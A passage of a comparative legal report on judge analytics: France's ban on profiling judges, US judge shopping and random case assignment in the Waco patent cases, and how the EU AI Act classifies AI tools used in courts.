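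Some of this criticism is weaker than it first seems. The five-year maximum comes from a general data offence, not one created for researchers. The Conseil constitutionnel described the ban as a measure against profiling through data processing, so ordinary legal commentary is unlikely to be a crime. Public researchers can sign agreements with the Cour de cassation to obtain sets of rulings redacted to suit their project. Zambrano has modelled individual appeal judges, so research of this kind has not stopped altogether. But none of this gives researchers an exemption, and a cautious university would still advise against a study that compares judges by name.

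A second group of critics argues that the ban, and the proposals to hide names altogether, make judges less accountable. The Syndicat de la magistrature and several lawyers' unions cite Article 15 of the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, which entitles society to hold public officials to account. They add that judges who sign their decisions publicly take more care over their reasons. Parties also need to know who a judge is to request a different one on grounds of bias.

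Ludet's group replied that these arguments confuse the trial with what happens afterwards. The parties learn the judge's name during the case, hearings are open to the public, and higher courts correct mistakes. French courts also rule in the name of the French people, so the group attaches less importance to the individual judge than common-law countries do. This reply answers the concern about secret judges, but it does not help a party who suspects a pattern of bias. Such a pattern appears only across many cases, and the ban forbids the most direct way of finding it.

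The third objection is that the ban favours those who already know the judges. A large firm whose lawyers appear before the same court every week can pool what they remember. A lawyer from another city, or a person without a lawyer, lacks this knowledge and is not allowed to buy analytics as a substitute. The law's wording treats all litigants alike, as the constitutional court said, but its effects are unequal. Legalising judge analytics would not necessarily remove the inequality, however, because some litigants might be unable to afford a subscription.

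### What the ban has changed

Ludet's working group heard from more than 60 people and found that no one had been prosecuted under the ban by July 2025, from which it inferred that the offence was ineffective. According to the group, profiling continues unofficially and in private, often starting with a web search and partly for forum shopping. The report does not estimate how common this is, and the secrecy it describes would make that difficult.

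Despite the lack of prosecutions, legal publishers and legal-technology companies in the visible market obey the ban. They told the working group that removing judges' names would not affect their business, since they already have no right to exploit those names. Some asked for the parties' names, which would let them link successive rulings in the same dispute.

France's legal-technology industry has grown despite the ban. Many companies have appeared over the past decade, and the economy ministry's enterprise department describes the sector as one of the most dynamic in Europe. Its products search case law, draft documents and estimate compensation, none of which requires profiling individual judges. The ban therefore seems to have cost the industry little, although nobody has measured what a French market in judge analytics would have been worth.

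The ban would be difficult to enforce. The working group noted that nobody really monitors compliance, and that the growing power of AI makes it trivial to score judges. A prosecutor can identify a public website like Supra Legem, but would learn of a spreadsheet inside a law firm or a conversation with a chatbot only if someone who had seen it complained.

### The fight over publishing names

Pressure to remove judges' names grew as France published more rulings. By July 2025 the Judilibre database held nearly 1.3 million decisions, and the authorities expected to add about two million a year once every court took part. Judges also faced more insults and threats on social media. A December 2024 Senate report on generative AI and the legal professions recommended hiding the names of judges and clerks.

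The 2019 law already lets the president of a court hide the name of a judge or clerk if publication would threaten the safety or privacy of that person or those close to them. Anyone concerned can then ask a designated judge of the Cour de cassation to hide or restore the information, and can appeal that judge's decision to the president of the Cour de cassation. Ludet's group found that the procedure is slow and little known, and that practice varies widely between courts. It also puts the burden on individuals, since a clerk has to know that a ruling will soon appear online, foresee the danger and prove it in time. The rules do not specify whether publication stops while the request is pending.

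In May 2025 the justice minister supported hiding the names. The following month UNSA-SJ and USM, unions representing clerks and judges, wrote to the minister urging that the names be systematically removed (UNSA-SJ et USM, 2025). In July the working group backed this almost unanimously and recommended hiding lawyers' names too. The national bar council opposed hiding judges' names, but wanted lawyers' names hidden as well if judges' names were.

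The working group found little evidence of danger, with only one confirmed case of intimidation that came directly from open data. In that case, holidaymakers confronted a judge about rulings they had found online. Most threats arise earlier, during the trial, when the judge's name is known anyway. The group recommended removing names as a precaution, because nobody can withdraw a name once it has spread online.

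Parliament adopted the profiling ban so that France could publish judges' names safely, but the ban became an argument for removing them. In 2017, supporters of publication could argue that the names made case law easier to understand and predict. Ludet's group answered that the 2019 ban had made those uses illegal, so little benefit remained to weigh against the risks.

The working group also proposed letting publishers, technology companies and other professional users pay, under contract, for versions of the rulings with fewer redactions or none. The ban on profiling would still apply, but these users would hold data that the public no longer had. In November 2025, slides from the Council of Europe (2025) still listed removing judges' names among the ideas France was considering.

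The government then put the proposal into a criminal justice bill, the *Projet de loi sur la justice criminelle et le respect des victimes* (Sénat, 2026, committee version of 8 April). Article 10 provided for removing the names of judges, clerks and lawyers from open data and from copies given to outsiders. The Senate took lawyers out of the article, on the grounds that their situation was different and some of their representatives had reservations. An amendment to put them back was proposed in the Assemblée nationale.

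The National Assembly instead voted in June 2026 to delete Article 10. Houlié (2026) argued in *Amendement n° 6* that rulings without names would be harder to understand and analyse. K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues (2026) added in *Amendement n° 26* that well-funded private companies could keep building their own databases while citizens and independent researchers lost access. The Assembly adopted both amendments, so its version of the bill, unlike the Senate's, keeps the 2019 compromise, under which courts publish the names, individual judges and clerks can ask for removal, and profiling is a crime.

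### The state's own attempts at prediction

Around the time France was restricting judge analytics, its justice ministry ran two experiments in predicting court outcomes. Neither led to a tool that courts adopted.

In spring 2017, judges at the appeal courts of Rennes and Douai tested software from Predictice, a French start-up. The program analysed earlier rulings to estimate the likely result of a claim and the compensation that courts had awarded in similar cases. The justice ministry hoped that these figures would help judges decide more consistently.

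According to CEPEJ's 2018 ethical charter on AI in judicial systems, the judges found that the version they tested added nothing useful to their deliberations. Some results were absurd because the program failed to distinguish words that appeared in a ruling from the reasons that determined the outcome. For example, a ruling on unfair dismissal might mention an employee's illness only to explain why a hearing took place late. A program that relies on word patterns could treat the illness as a reason for higher compensation.

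The trial was short and tested an early product, so it is weak evidence of what current software can do. The judges also had less to gain from the software than lawyers would, because French judges already had their own databases of appeal rulings and needed to know why earlier courts had reached a figure more than how often they had done so. Predictice continued to sell its software to lawyers and insurers after the trial.

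The ministry's second project, DataJust, aimed to estimate compensation for personal injuries. A decree of 27 March 2020 allowed the ministry to develop an algorithm for two years, using appeal rulings from 2017 to 2019. The algorithm was to extract the injuries, the sums the parties had claimed or offered, and the sums the courts had awarded. The ministry wanted to use the results to draw up an indicative scale of compensation, encourage settlements and inform judges.

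Lawyers and victims' groups feared that judges would treat an indicative scale as a fixed tariff and pay less attention to each victim's circumstances. The data also left out settled claims and judgments that neither side appealed. Several groups challenged the decree before the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, which upheld it on 30 December 2021.

The ministry abandoned DataJust two weeks later, even though the project had survived the legal challenge. The ministry had concluded that the task was too complex and that a reliable algorithm would need far more resources. Personal injury awards depend on many separate losses, such as pain, future care and lost earnings, and judges describe these losses in different ways.

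The Cour de cassation has since concentrated on less ambitious tools. In April 2025 its AI working group reported on uses such as sorting appeals, finding links between cases and searching documents. In October 2026 the court adopted an ethics charter, which its *IA : la Cour se dote d’une charte éthique* (2026) presents as stricter than regulation requires. The court justifies this by its particular role, which is to check whether lower courts applied the law correctly, not to decide the facts again.

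## United States: open judge analytics and the choice of court

American companies openly sell statistics about named judges, and no federal law forbids it. France banned such statistics partly out of fear that litigants would use them to choose a court. The United States is a good place to examine that fear because plaintiffs there can often choose among several courts and sometimes pick the judge. In the best-documented case, patent owners filed lawsuits in large numbers with a single judge in Waco, Texas, until the court began assigning the lawsuits at random.

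### What the products show

Lex Machina covers more than 8,000 judges and all 94 federal district courts, where most federal lawsuits begin, according to LexisNexis' *Lex Machina Legal Analytics Software*. Subscribers can look up a judge's record on motions and damages, and how long similar cases take to reach each stage. Docket Alarm's *Motion Analytics* describes a rival product that also breaks down the results of motions by party and law firm.

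People can use these tools to answer very narrow questions. vLex's *Using Federal Analytics* explains how to search Docket Alarm's data with more than 220 labels for types of motion, for example to find how often a judge grants motions to strike. But narrower searches produce percentages based on smaller samples.

Vendors openly promote judge analytics as a way to choose a court. Lex Machina's *Understand Your Judge or Court* includes the question "What's the best venue for my client?" A brochure for LexisNexis' *Lexis+ Litigation Analytics* advertises side-by-side comparisons of up to four federal districts and judges under the heading "Select Better Venues".

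LexisNexis and vLex now also sell assistants built on large language models. These can work from the text of a judge's orders as well as from counts of their outcomes, so a lawyer can ask in ordinary language why a judge tends to deny a certain motion and have the assistant draft a brief that addresses those reasons. This speeds up research, but it adds no rulings to the judge's record, and the model may misread an order or invent one. The accuracy studies by Katz, Zambrano and Raina tested research models, so they don't show how well commercial products forecast a named judge's rulings.

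All these are party-side tools. American courts have predictive software of their own, such as pretrial risk scores, which raises separate questions.

### Why a French-style ban would be hard to adopt

Federal court filings are public records, and federal judges' opinions have no copyright. The courts' online system, PACER, charges for every page a user loads, including search results, as Techdirt complained in July 2026. These fees make it expensive to copy millions of documents, which favours established companies over researchers and start-ups. The fees don't limit what a buyer may do with the documents.

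The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, is a greater obstacle to a ban. In *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a state could not penalise a broadcaster for accurately reporting a name from public court records. In *Landmark Communications v. Virginia* (1978), it overturned a newspaper's conviction for reporting on a confidential inquiry into a judge, rejecting the argument that protecting judges' reputations justified punishing accurate reporting.

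*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) is the closest parallel to judge analytics. Pharmacies in Vermont sold records of what each doctor prescribed, and data companies turned them into reports that helped drug salespeople decide how to approach each doctor. Vermont restricted the sale and use of these records for marketing unless the doctor agreed. The Supreme Court struck down the law, reasoning that creating and sharing information is generally speech. A ban on profiling judges would probably be even harder to defend, because judges are public officials and their rulings are public.

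The Constitution allows some protection for judges. In 2022 Congress let federal judges have their home addresses and similar personal details removed from the internet, but that law does not stop anyone from analysing their rulings. A government defending a French-style ban would probably have to prove that the ban prevented a serious harm and that no measure less restrictive of speech would work. If the harm is that litigants choose their judges, assigning judges at random is an obvious alternative. This is a prediction, since American courts have not had to decide on such a ban.

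### How choosing a court can mean choosing a judge

A plaintiff can sue only in a court that has power over the defendant and that the law allows to hear that type of case. A patent owner may sue an American company in its state of incorporation, or in a federal district where the company has infringed the patent and has an established place of business. A large company with offices across the country can therefore face suits in many districts. A defendant who asks to move the case must show that another court is "clearly more convenient" (Helmers and Love, 2025, *Welcome to Waco! The impact of judge shopping on litigation*).

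The district then assigns the case to a judge. Vladeck points out in *18. The Growing Abuse of Single-Judge Divisions* that Congress decides which districts may hear a case but lets each district divide the work among its judges. Many districts contain several divisions, each with its own courthouse, and assign each case to a judge in the division where the plaintiff filed it. A plaintiff who files in a division with only one judge therefore chooses the judge too, as the joiner did in the hotel dispute.

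The value of a prediction to a plaintiff depends on how freely the plaintiff can choose the court. Suppose a claim brings $1 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If it has a 40% chance of winning before one judge and a 55% chance before another, it is worth $400,000 on average before the first and $550,000 before the second. Moving the case to the second judge is therefore worth an average of $150,000, minus any extra costs for travel or local lawyers. The plaintiff can gain even without a trial, because a defendant who is more likely to lose will usually pay more to settle.

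Better odds can also make an otherwise unprofitable lawsuit worth filing. A plaintiff who spends $450,000 going to trial on the same claim would, on average, lose $50,000 with the first judge but gain $100,000 with the second.

The $150,000 figure is only as reliable as the two percentages behind it. If the 55% comes from 22 wins in 40 comparable cases, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 69%, so the true advantage could be close to zero. Earlier plaintiffs may also have had stronger claims than this plaintiff.

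Random assignment of judges makes even a correct prediction less valuable. Suppose ten judges share a court's cases, and one gives the plaintiff a 55% chance of winning while the other nine each give 40%. The overall chance of winning in that court is 41.5%, and the advantage of filing there falls from $150,000 to $15,000. *Do Judicial Assignments Matter?* (Ganglmair, Helmers and Love, 2024) uses the same reasoning in a model of patent suits, multiplying the benefit of a favourable judge by the chance of getting that judge.

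### The rise and fall of patent cases in Waco

Alan Albright, a former patent litigator, became a federal judge in September 2018 and chose to sit in Waco, where he was the division's only judge. Waco has little technology industry, but it belongs to the Western District of Texas, which also includes Austin. A patent owner could therefore sue any company with an office in Austin by filing 100 miles away in Waco.

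In the year before Albright arrived, Waco received about three patent cases a quarter. Over the next three years the district received about 140 a quarter, nearly all of them Albright's. By 2020 Waco was receiving more than a fifth of the country's new patent suits.

Albright's procedures favoured patent owners. The standard timetable aimed for a trial about 18 months after the first case conference. This made it harder for defendants to challenge a patent at the US patent office's appeal board. The board takes about as long to finish a review, and it often declines to start one if a court will hold a trial first. According to Helmers and Love, in the first three years Albright also denied every motion to throw out a patent for ineligible subject matter.

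Helmers and Love estimated how many suits were new and how many plaintiffs would otherwise have filed elsewhere. They compared suits in other districts that the plaintiff could have filed in West Texas with suits that the plaintiff could not. After Albright's arrival, the first group shrank relative to the second. The researchers concluded that over 33 months Waco drew 881 cases away from other courts and attracted another 460 that nobody would otherwise have filed. Companies that enforce patents without making products from them filed 321 of those extra cases. The estimates assume that, without Albright, the two groups would have followed similar trends.

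On 25 July 2022 the district's chief judge ordered that Waco's new patent cases be assigned at random among 12 judges. Southeast Texas Record published Lex Machina's counts showing how Albright's caseload changed in *Judge Albright continued to lead in patent filings in 2021* and, for the following year, *Despite decline in filings, Texas' Western District still top spot*. Lex Machina (2024) and Legal Newsline give later figures, and the most recent count is in Bloomberg Law's *Judge Albright’s Exit to Reverberate Among Texas Patent Cases* (2026).

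| Period | Albright's new patent cases | Share of US patent cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 932 | 23% |
| 2022 (random assignment from July) | 678 | 18% |
| 2023 | 234 | 7.5% |
| 2024 | 124 | About 3% |
| April 2025 to April 2026 | Over 130 | About 3% |

The 2023 figure is Lex Machina's three-year total minus the figures for the two earlier years. The last two percentages use approximate national totals. The last row also reflects Albright's move to Austin.

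Albright's share fell gradually because random assignment initially had a large exception: the district usually sent a new suit to the judge who had handled earlier suits over the same patents, and Albright had handled hundreds. He still received nearly half of Waco's new patent cases in the first seven months after the order, according to the law firm Goodwin (2023), which used Lex Machina's data. In May 2024 a new order required parties to file a motion to have a related case assigned to the same judge, as RPX's *Judge Albright’s Caseload Remained Slim in Q3 Due to Waco Assignment Order* reports.

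Ganglmair and colleagues left out these related cases to isolate the effect of random assignment. Albright's share of Waco's unrelated patent cases fell from 100% to 11%, and monthly filings of such cases there fell 71%, from 76 to 22. This is strong evidence that many plaintiffs had chosen Waco because of the judge. Two of the three researchers received funding from a trade association for the computer and communications industry, an industry that patent owners often sue.

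Some of the drop may have had other causes, because patent filings also fell nationally in 2022 and 2023. National filings then rose to a ten-year high of 4,547 in 2025, according to Global Legal Post's *US district court patent filings hit 10-year high in 2025*, but Albright's share did not recover.

Many patent owners moved to other courts where they could predict the judge. RPX's *Judge Gilstrap Was Still on Top in 2025* (2026) reports that Judge Rodney Gilstrap of the Eastern District of Texas handled 19% of the country's new patent litigation in 2025. The Western District's random assignment also covered only patent cases filed in Waco. Bloomberg Law reported that by April 2026, when Albright announced plans to leave the bench that August, Judge David Counts was receiving more patent cases in another of the district's single-judge divisions.

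### The Judicial Conference's 2024 policy

Political cases raised the same problem. Conservative activists sued in Amarillo, Texas, where they could expect to get Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk, who suspended the federal approval of the abortion drug mifepristone. Such decisions affect the whole country, so the choice of judge matters to many people outside the case.

In March 2024 the Judicial Conference, the policymaking body of the federal courts, recommended random assignment across a whole district for civil suits that seek to block or enforce a state law or policy throughout a state, or a federal one throughout the country. Van Tatenhove (2024), the judge who chaired the responsible committee, set out the details in *Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in the District Courts*. To stop plaintiffs from evading the policy, the guidance recommends reassigning a case if the plaintiff adds a request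 for a statewide or nationwide order soon after filing. It also advises courts to avoid predictable assignment in other civil cases, including patent cases, but it does not apply to criminal cases.

The conference announced the policy on 12 March. Three days later, after judges and conservative politicians objected, it made clear that courts did not have to comply, as ABA Journal's *U.S. courts clarify policy limiting 'judge shopping'* reports. Federal law lets each district set its own assignment rules. The Northern District of Texas, which includes Amarillo, decided within weeks to keep its existing rules.

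That district still assigned cases by division in September 2026. The federal government itself increasingly files cases there, according to KERA News' *Fort Worth-based Chief Judge Reed O’Connor can heavily influence some federal policy* (2026). The Western District has kept random assignment for Waco's patent cases, but it adopted that rule two years before the national policy.

Early evidence suggests that the policy has not worked. *Klerman & Klerman on Forum Shopping and Judge Shopping* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) presents Daniel and Alex Klerman's study of challenges to the Biden and Trump administrations' immigration policies. Liberal and conservative plaintiffs both chose favourable courts, but only conservatives chose individual judges. The Klermans found no sign that the policy had curbed either practice, though they describe the evidence as limited.

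Congress could make random assignment compulsory. A Senate bill from 2024 would have written the conference's policy into law. Another, from 2023, would have capped the chance of getting any particular judge at 25%. Under that cap, choosing the better judge's court in the $1 million example would still be worth $37,500 if the other judges there offered a 40% chance of winning.

### Whether analytics caused the shopping

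Judge shopping is older than today's analytics products. Ganglmair and colleagues cite research from 1999 that found it in bankruptcy cases. Patent owners did not need an analytics subscription to learn about Albright either, because he gave interviews and spoke at conferences to attract patent cases, and the favourable timetable was in a public order. Within three months of his arrival, several out-of-town law firms had opened offices in Waco. *Forum Selling*, by Klerman and Reilly, describes a similar pattern in the Eastern District of Texas, where judges shaped their procedures to attract patent owners.

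In the political cases, too, statistics add little when one judge hears every case in a division and already has a national reputation. A litigant can learn about the judge's views from their career, the president who appointed them and a few prominent rulings.

Analytics may matter more in ordinary cases before less famous judges, because it gives outsiders some of what local lawyers know from experience. Analytics could therefore spread forum shopping to more litigants and types of case, even if it didn't start forum shopping in Waco.

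The Waco studies cannot measure that effect, because they track where patent owners sued and not what software their lawyers used. A better test would follow filings as an analytics company adds new courts to its product. If cases moved towards the judges with the most favourable figures soon after those figures became available, and didn't move in courts without coverage, the software would be a likely cause. For now, the evidence supports only the conclusion that analytics makes judges' known preferences easier to learn and may reveal some that were not widely known.

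The data also helped outsiders detect judge shopping. Journalists and lawyers used Lex Machina's counts to show how many patent cases went to Albright. Ganglmair and colleagues compared how Albright and other judges in the district handled randomly assigned cases.

### Hiding the data or assigning cases at random

Hiding judges' names or banning analytics about them prevents public rankings from pressuring judges or misleading litigants, and makes it harder for newcomers to find a favourable judge. But it doesn't stop litigants from choosing their judge. If Texas had had the French ban in 2018, patent owners could still have read Albright's timetable, listened to his speeches and filed in Waco.

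Random assignment prevents plaintiffs from choosing among the judges who share a pool of cases. It works even if everyone knows each judge's record, and it makes comparisons between judges more reliable. However, it does not address public pressure on judges or unequal access to the data.

Random assignment is the better remedy for judge shopping, but it has drawbacks. A case may go to a judge far from the witnesses or with little experience of the subject. Ganglmair and colleagues describe the change in Waco as a shift from a fast, possibly biased expert to slower, less specialized judges who might be less biased. Random assignment within one district also leaves plaintiffs free to choose another district, as the growth of Gilstrap's caseload shows.

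The Klermans would close that gap by randomly assigning lawsuits of national importance to judges across the whole country. *Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* (2026) argues that plaintiffs seek out favourable procedures as well as sympathetic views, and that reforms limited to particular courts or types of case won't end judge shopping. It proposes instead to give both sides some ability to choose the judge, so that plaintiffs no longer have that advantage alone.

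## European Union: how the AI Act treats AI in courts

The European Union's AI Act regulates software that helps judges decide cases. A program that drafts rulings for a court, for example, is a high-risk system and subject to special duties. The Act largely leaves alone software that helps lawyers study judges. A program that tells a lawyer how a judge usually rules is not high-risk, even though it profiles a named person. France's ban on profiling judges therefore restricts a practice that the Act largely does not.

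The Act entered into force in August 2024, but most of its duties for court software start only in December 2027. The fullest guide to what those duties will cover is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment on 19 May. The guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

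The guidelines also appear to be unfinished. The European Commission's information page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, describes a draft open for comment until 23 July 2026. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* of 24 November (Uuk, 2026) did not mention that the guidelines had been adopted.

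### The two conditions

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI in eight areas, including employment, policing and justice. Point 8(a), which covers courts, applies to AI intended for use by judicial authorities, or on their behalf, to help them research and interpret facts and the law and apply the law to a concrete set of facts.

Recital 61, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, gives the reasons: such software can affect democracy, the rule of law and the right to a fair trial. AI may support judges, but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital is not binding by itself, and no article of the Act expressly forbids an automated judgment.

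A vendor's promise that a judge will approve every result does not exempt a system from point 8(a). The European Commission looks at the purpose for which the provider, usually the developer, offers the system, and human oversight is itself one of the duties the Act imposes on high-risk systems.

The first condition concerns who will use the software. "Judicial authority" mainly means courts and judges. It excludes the bodies that manage courts. It also excludes regulators such as competition authorities, even though their decisions can resemble judgments. Public prosecutors usually come under the Act's separate entry for law enforcement.

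Outside experts act on a court's behalf only if the court appoints and instructs them. In the invented hotel dispute, software for an engineer appointed by the judge to examine the warped doors could meet this condition, but software for the joiner's own expert would not, because that expert works for a party. The European Commission excludes tools for parties and their lawyers for the same reason.

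The second condition concerns the task the system helps with. The Act joins "researching and interpreting facts and the law" to "applying the law" with the word "and", but the Commission treats the two as alternatives, so help with either is enough. Reading the "and" literally would exempt a program that weighs the evidence and leaves the judge only to apply the law, which fits poorly with the concern for fair trials in recital 61. A vendor could still argue that the Commission's reading stretches the wording.

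Point 8(a) also covers similar tools for settling disputes outside court, if the outcome has legal effects for the parties. Software that helps an arbitrator reach a binding award is therefore high-risk, but software for a mediator usually is not, because mediation normally ends in a voluntary agreement. For consumer disputes, the European Commission considers it enough that the outcome binds the trader.

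### Where the Commission draws the line

The draft guidelines apply these conditions to common kinds of court software:

| What the software does | Status in the draft | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts small-claims decisions or orders for payment | High-risk | It is close to the decision |
| Analyses the facts of a case and selects precedents | High-risk | It helps apply the law |
| Recommends whether a claim is admissible | High-risk | It makes a substantive assessment |
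| Labels incoming claims by type | Exempt | The task is narrow and preparatory |
| Searches case law by keyword or area of law | Not high-risk | It finds sources without interpreting them |
| Transcribes hearings | Outside point 8(a) | It does not analyse what people said |
| Builds a chronology from the evidence | Outside point 8(a) | It organises facts without evaluating them |
| Assigns cases by workload or specialisation | Outside point 8(a) | The task is administrative |

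The entry on orders for payment matters for countries such as Estonia that have automated them. The European Commission allows no exemption for AI that drafts these orders, even though the claims are small or undisputed. A program that only follows fixed rules written by people may fall outside the Act, which defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs.

Programs that build chronologies are harder to classify than the table suggests. They select which events to include, so they can omit a decisive fact, just as a summary can. The Commission treats such a program as a filing aid as long as it draws no conclusions from the evidence. It is stricter about software that selects the key arguments from a hearing transcript, although both kinds of software affect what a busy judge sees first.

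Case assignment is similarly hard to call purely administrative, because the patent cases in Waco showed how much the choice of judge can matter to the parties. The Commission would reassess assignment software if it also decided legal questions, such as whether the court has jurisdiction or whether a panel should hear the case. Software that assigned cases according to each judge's past behaviour could also fall under Annex III's entry on employment, which covers allocating tasks on that basis.

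Vendors cannot avoid the high-risk label by splitting one product into harmless parts. The European Commission gives the example of a system for repetitive claims that groups them by their facts, finds earlier rulings and suggests text for the decision. The grouping function alone could be exempt, but the three functions together may influence the outcome, so the Commission assesses them as one system. It applies the same approach to AI agents that coordinate their work.

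### The exemptions, and why profiling removes them

Article 6(3) exempts a system that meets the conditions of Annex III but doesn't materially influence decisions. The provider makes this assessment itself and has to show that the system does at least one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as extracting the names of parties and witnesses so that staff can send summonses.
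- It improves work that a person has already completed. Proofreading a judgment qualifies, and so does pointing out factual questions that a draft judgment has missed, provided the software does not answer them.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews the result. The Act's own example is software that looks for anomalies in a teacher's grades.
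- It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing documents.

The European Commission wants providers to interpret these exemptions narrowly. For example, sorting documents by type is a procedural task, but marking them as "useful" or "less useful" is not, because it involves judging what matters.

The third exemption could cover some deviation alerts, provided the software runs after the judge has finished assessing the case. It may show how the ruling differs from earlier decisions, but may not propose a new result. Someone must then properly review the difference, taking into account everything the judge considered the first time. An alert that simply stayed red until the judge changed the award would not meet these conditions.

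In the hotel dispute, the court's software drafted an award of €60,000 before the judge raised it to €80,000. A warning about the higher figure would come from the same system that proposed the lower one. The Commission's approach to combined systems would therefore rule out the exemption, even if the warning might have qualified for it as a separate product.

None of the four exemptions applies if the system profiles people. The Act uses the definition of profiling in EU data protection law, which covers software that evaluates something personal, such as performance at work, reliability or behaviour. A program that extracts a defendant's address for a summons doesn't profile the defendant unless it also estimates whether the defendant will turn up.

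In one example in the draft, the European Commission would exempt software that checks officials' past decisions for inconsistencies without evaluating the officials themselves. In another, it would not exempt software that looks for deviations in hiring decisions and also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, because that amounts to profiling them. Software that checks rulings could likewise fall outside the exemption if it also assessed the judges who wrote them.

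Profiling does not make a system high-risk by itself, however. It only removes an exemption from systems that Annex III already covers.

### Four tools compared

**A law firm's judge analytics tool** is probably not high-risk. Point 8(a) does not apply because the firm acts for its client and not for the court, and the entry on employment does not apply because the firm does not employ or manage the judge. The tool could therefore rank every judge in a city by the damages they award without triggering the high-risk duties.

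The Commission could change this without a new law, because it can add a use to Annex III if the use falls within an existing area and poses risks at least as great as those already listed. Justice is one of those areas, and the Commission must review the list every year. To add judge analytics, it would need evidence of harm, which supporters of the French ban largely lacked.

A court's drafting tool is high-risk if it analyses the facts, finds the applicable law and writes all or part of the reasons. The classification is less clear when a judge uses a general chatbot for this work. The European Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of the chatbot's purpose if the provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows judges using the product.

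If a chatbot's provider clearly excludes court work, a court that adopts the chatbot for drafting judgments may legally become the provider. It would then take on the developer's duties for a model it did not build and cannot inspect. The draft does not settle how this would apply to a single judge who uses a public chatbot without permission, although the UNESCO survey of justice workers suggests that unofficial use is common.

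**A search engine** is generally not high-risk, but the draft gives two different reasons. The general explanation places advanced search tools outside point 8(a). In a later example, a database with natural-language search and automatic summaries is treated as helping judges interpret the law, but is exempt as a narrow procedural tool.

Whether a legal search engine counts as high-risk depends on what it analyses. A search for "defective doors" only retrieves documents. If a judge can enter the facts of a dispute and receive the most relevant precedents, the software is performing a task that the European Commission calls high-risk. Many modern search engines accept both kinds of query. Their classification then depends on the provider's stated purpose, which gives providers a reason to describe similar-case retrieval as ordinary search.

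**A court president's dashboard comparing judges** is the hardest of the four. Suppose the president of a court buys software that reads every ruling and compares each judge's awards, speed and reversal rate with those of colleagues. Point 8(a) probably does not apply, because the president is managing the court and the software does not help anyone decide a case.

Point 4 of Annex III might apply instead. It covers AI used to "monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of people in work-related relationships. The dashboard fits this description well, but the Act does not specify whether judges have a work-related relationship with their court or the state.

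In 2020 the CJEU held under other laws that Italian justices of the peace could be workers entitled to paid annual leave, and that judicial independence did not prevent this. The phrase "work-related relationships" is also broader than "employment contracts". On the other hand, the ruling on paid leave does not settle how to classify AI. Judges also hold a public office, no superior may instruct them how to decide a case, and many countries leave their evaluation to a judicial council.

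The question will probably remain unsettled until the CJEU decides it. If point 4 covers judges, the dashboard is high-risk, and its provider could not rely on the exemption for detecting patterns because comparing individual judges is profiling. Otherwise, software that a superior uses to evaluate judges would face fewer duties than software that drafts an undisputed payment order. A table of how many cases each judge closed would probably fall outside the Act either way, because counting is not AI.

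### What the high-risk duties require

The Act divides duties between the provider and the deployer, which here is the court. The provider must identify risks, reduce them and keep checking for new ones while the system is in use. It must train and test the system on relevant data that represent the people and cases the system will affect, and examine the data for bias. DataJust, France's abandoned compensation project, would have struggled to meet the requirement for representative data because its training data came only from appeal rulings.

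The provider must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions, but the Act sets no minimum figure. A court would still need to ask what the base rate was and whether the test used finished judgments. An independent body will not normally check the provider's work before sale. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*.

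The rules on human oversight affect judges most directly. Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, ignore its output and stop it. The court must choose overseers with the necessary training and authority. These rules give a judge the legal means to reject a draft, but they don't guarantee the time to check it. Only experiments can show whether awareness of automation bias reduces it.

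Before using a high-risk system, a court must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights. Under Article 27, the court must describe how and how often it will use the system, who may be affected, what could go wrong, how people will oversee the system and how to complain. The court must send the results to the authority that supervises the system, and update the assessment if these facts change.

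Courts do not yet have the official form for this assessment. The European Commission announced a draft questionnaire on 16 November 2026 in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, with comments open until 15 January 2027. A detailed questionnaire could reveal problems early, such as a tool for tenancy cases that works badly for tenants without lawyers. But courts will fill it in themselves, and a court that has already paid for the software has an incentive to find the risks acceptable.

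Litigants gain two rights that could help them detect such problems. The court must tell them if a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. If a decision based on the system's output harms their rights, Article 86 also lets them ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Suppose the judge in the hotel dispute had instead signed the software's €60,000 draft unchanged. The joinery firm might want to know where that figure came from. The judgment must already give legal reasons, but these might not mention the draft. The court could reply that the judge decided independently and that the award was not "based on" the output. The right is also tied mainly to people's fundamental rights, so it is unclear how far a company could use it in an ordinary contract dispute.

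### Who supervises a court

Each country must appoint an authority to supervise high-risk systems. For systems used in justice, Article 74 requires this to be either the data protection authority or another body with equivalent safeguards, including independence. The authority can demand documents from a provider and order it to correct or withdraw a system. For most companies, the maximum fine for breaching the main high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides to what extent its public bodies, including courts, can be fined.

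The authority has less freedom when it supervises courts, because Article 74 forbids it to affect judicial independence or interfere with courts acting in their judicial capacity. An inspector could probably check whether a vendor had tested its drafting tool for bias, but asking a judge why they accepted the tool's draft in a particular case would go too far.

Many unclear cases fall between these two examples. An inspector might, for instance, ask how often a court's judges change the drafts. The figures could reveal automation bias, but collecting them would also mean monitoring how judges work. EU data protection law contains a similar limit, and in a 2022 Dutch case the CJEU interpreted "judicial capacity" broadly enough to include giving journalists access to case documents. If the CJEU reads the AI Act the same way, authorities may be able to supervise vendors thoroughly but courts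 only lightly, which would leave appeals as the main check on a judge who relied on bad software.

### When the duties begin

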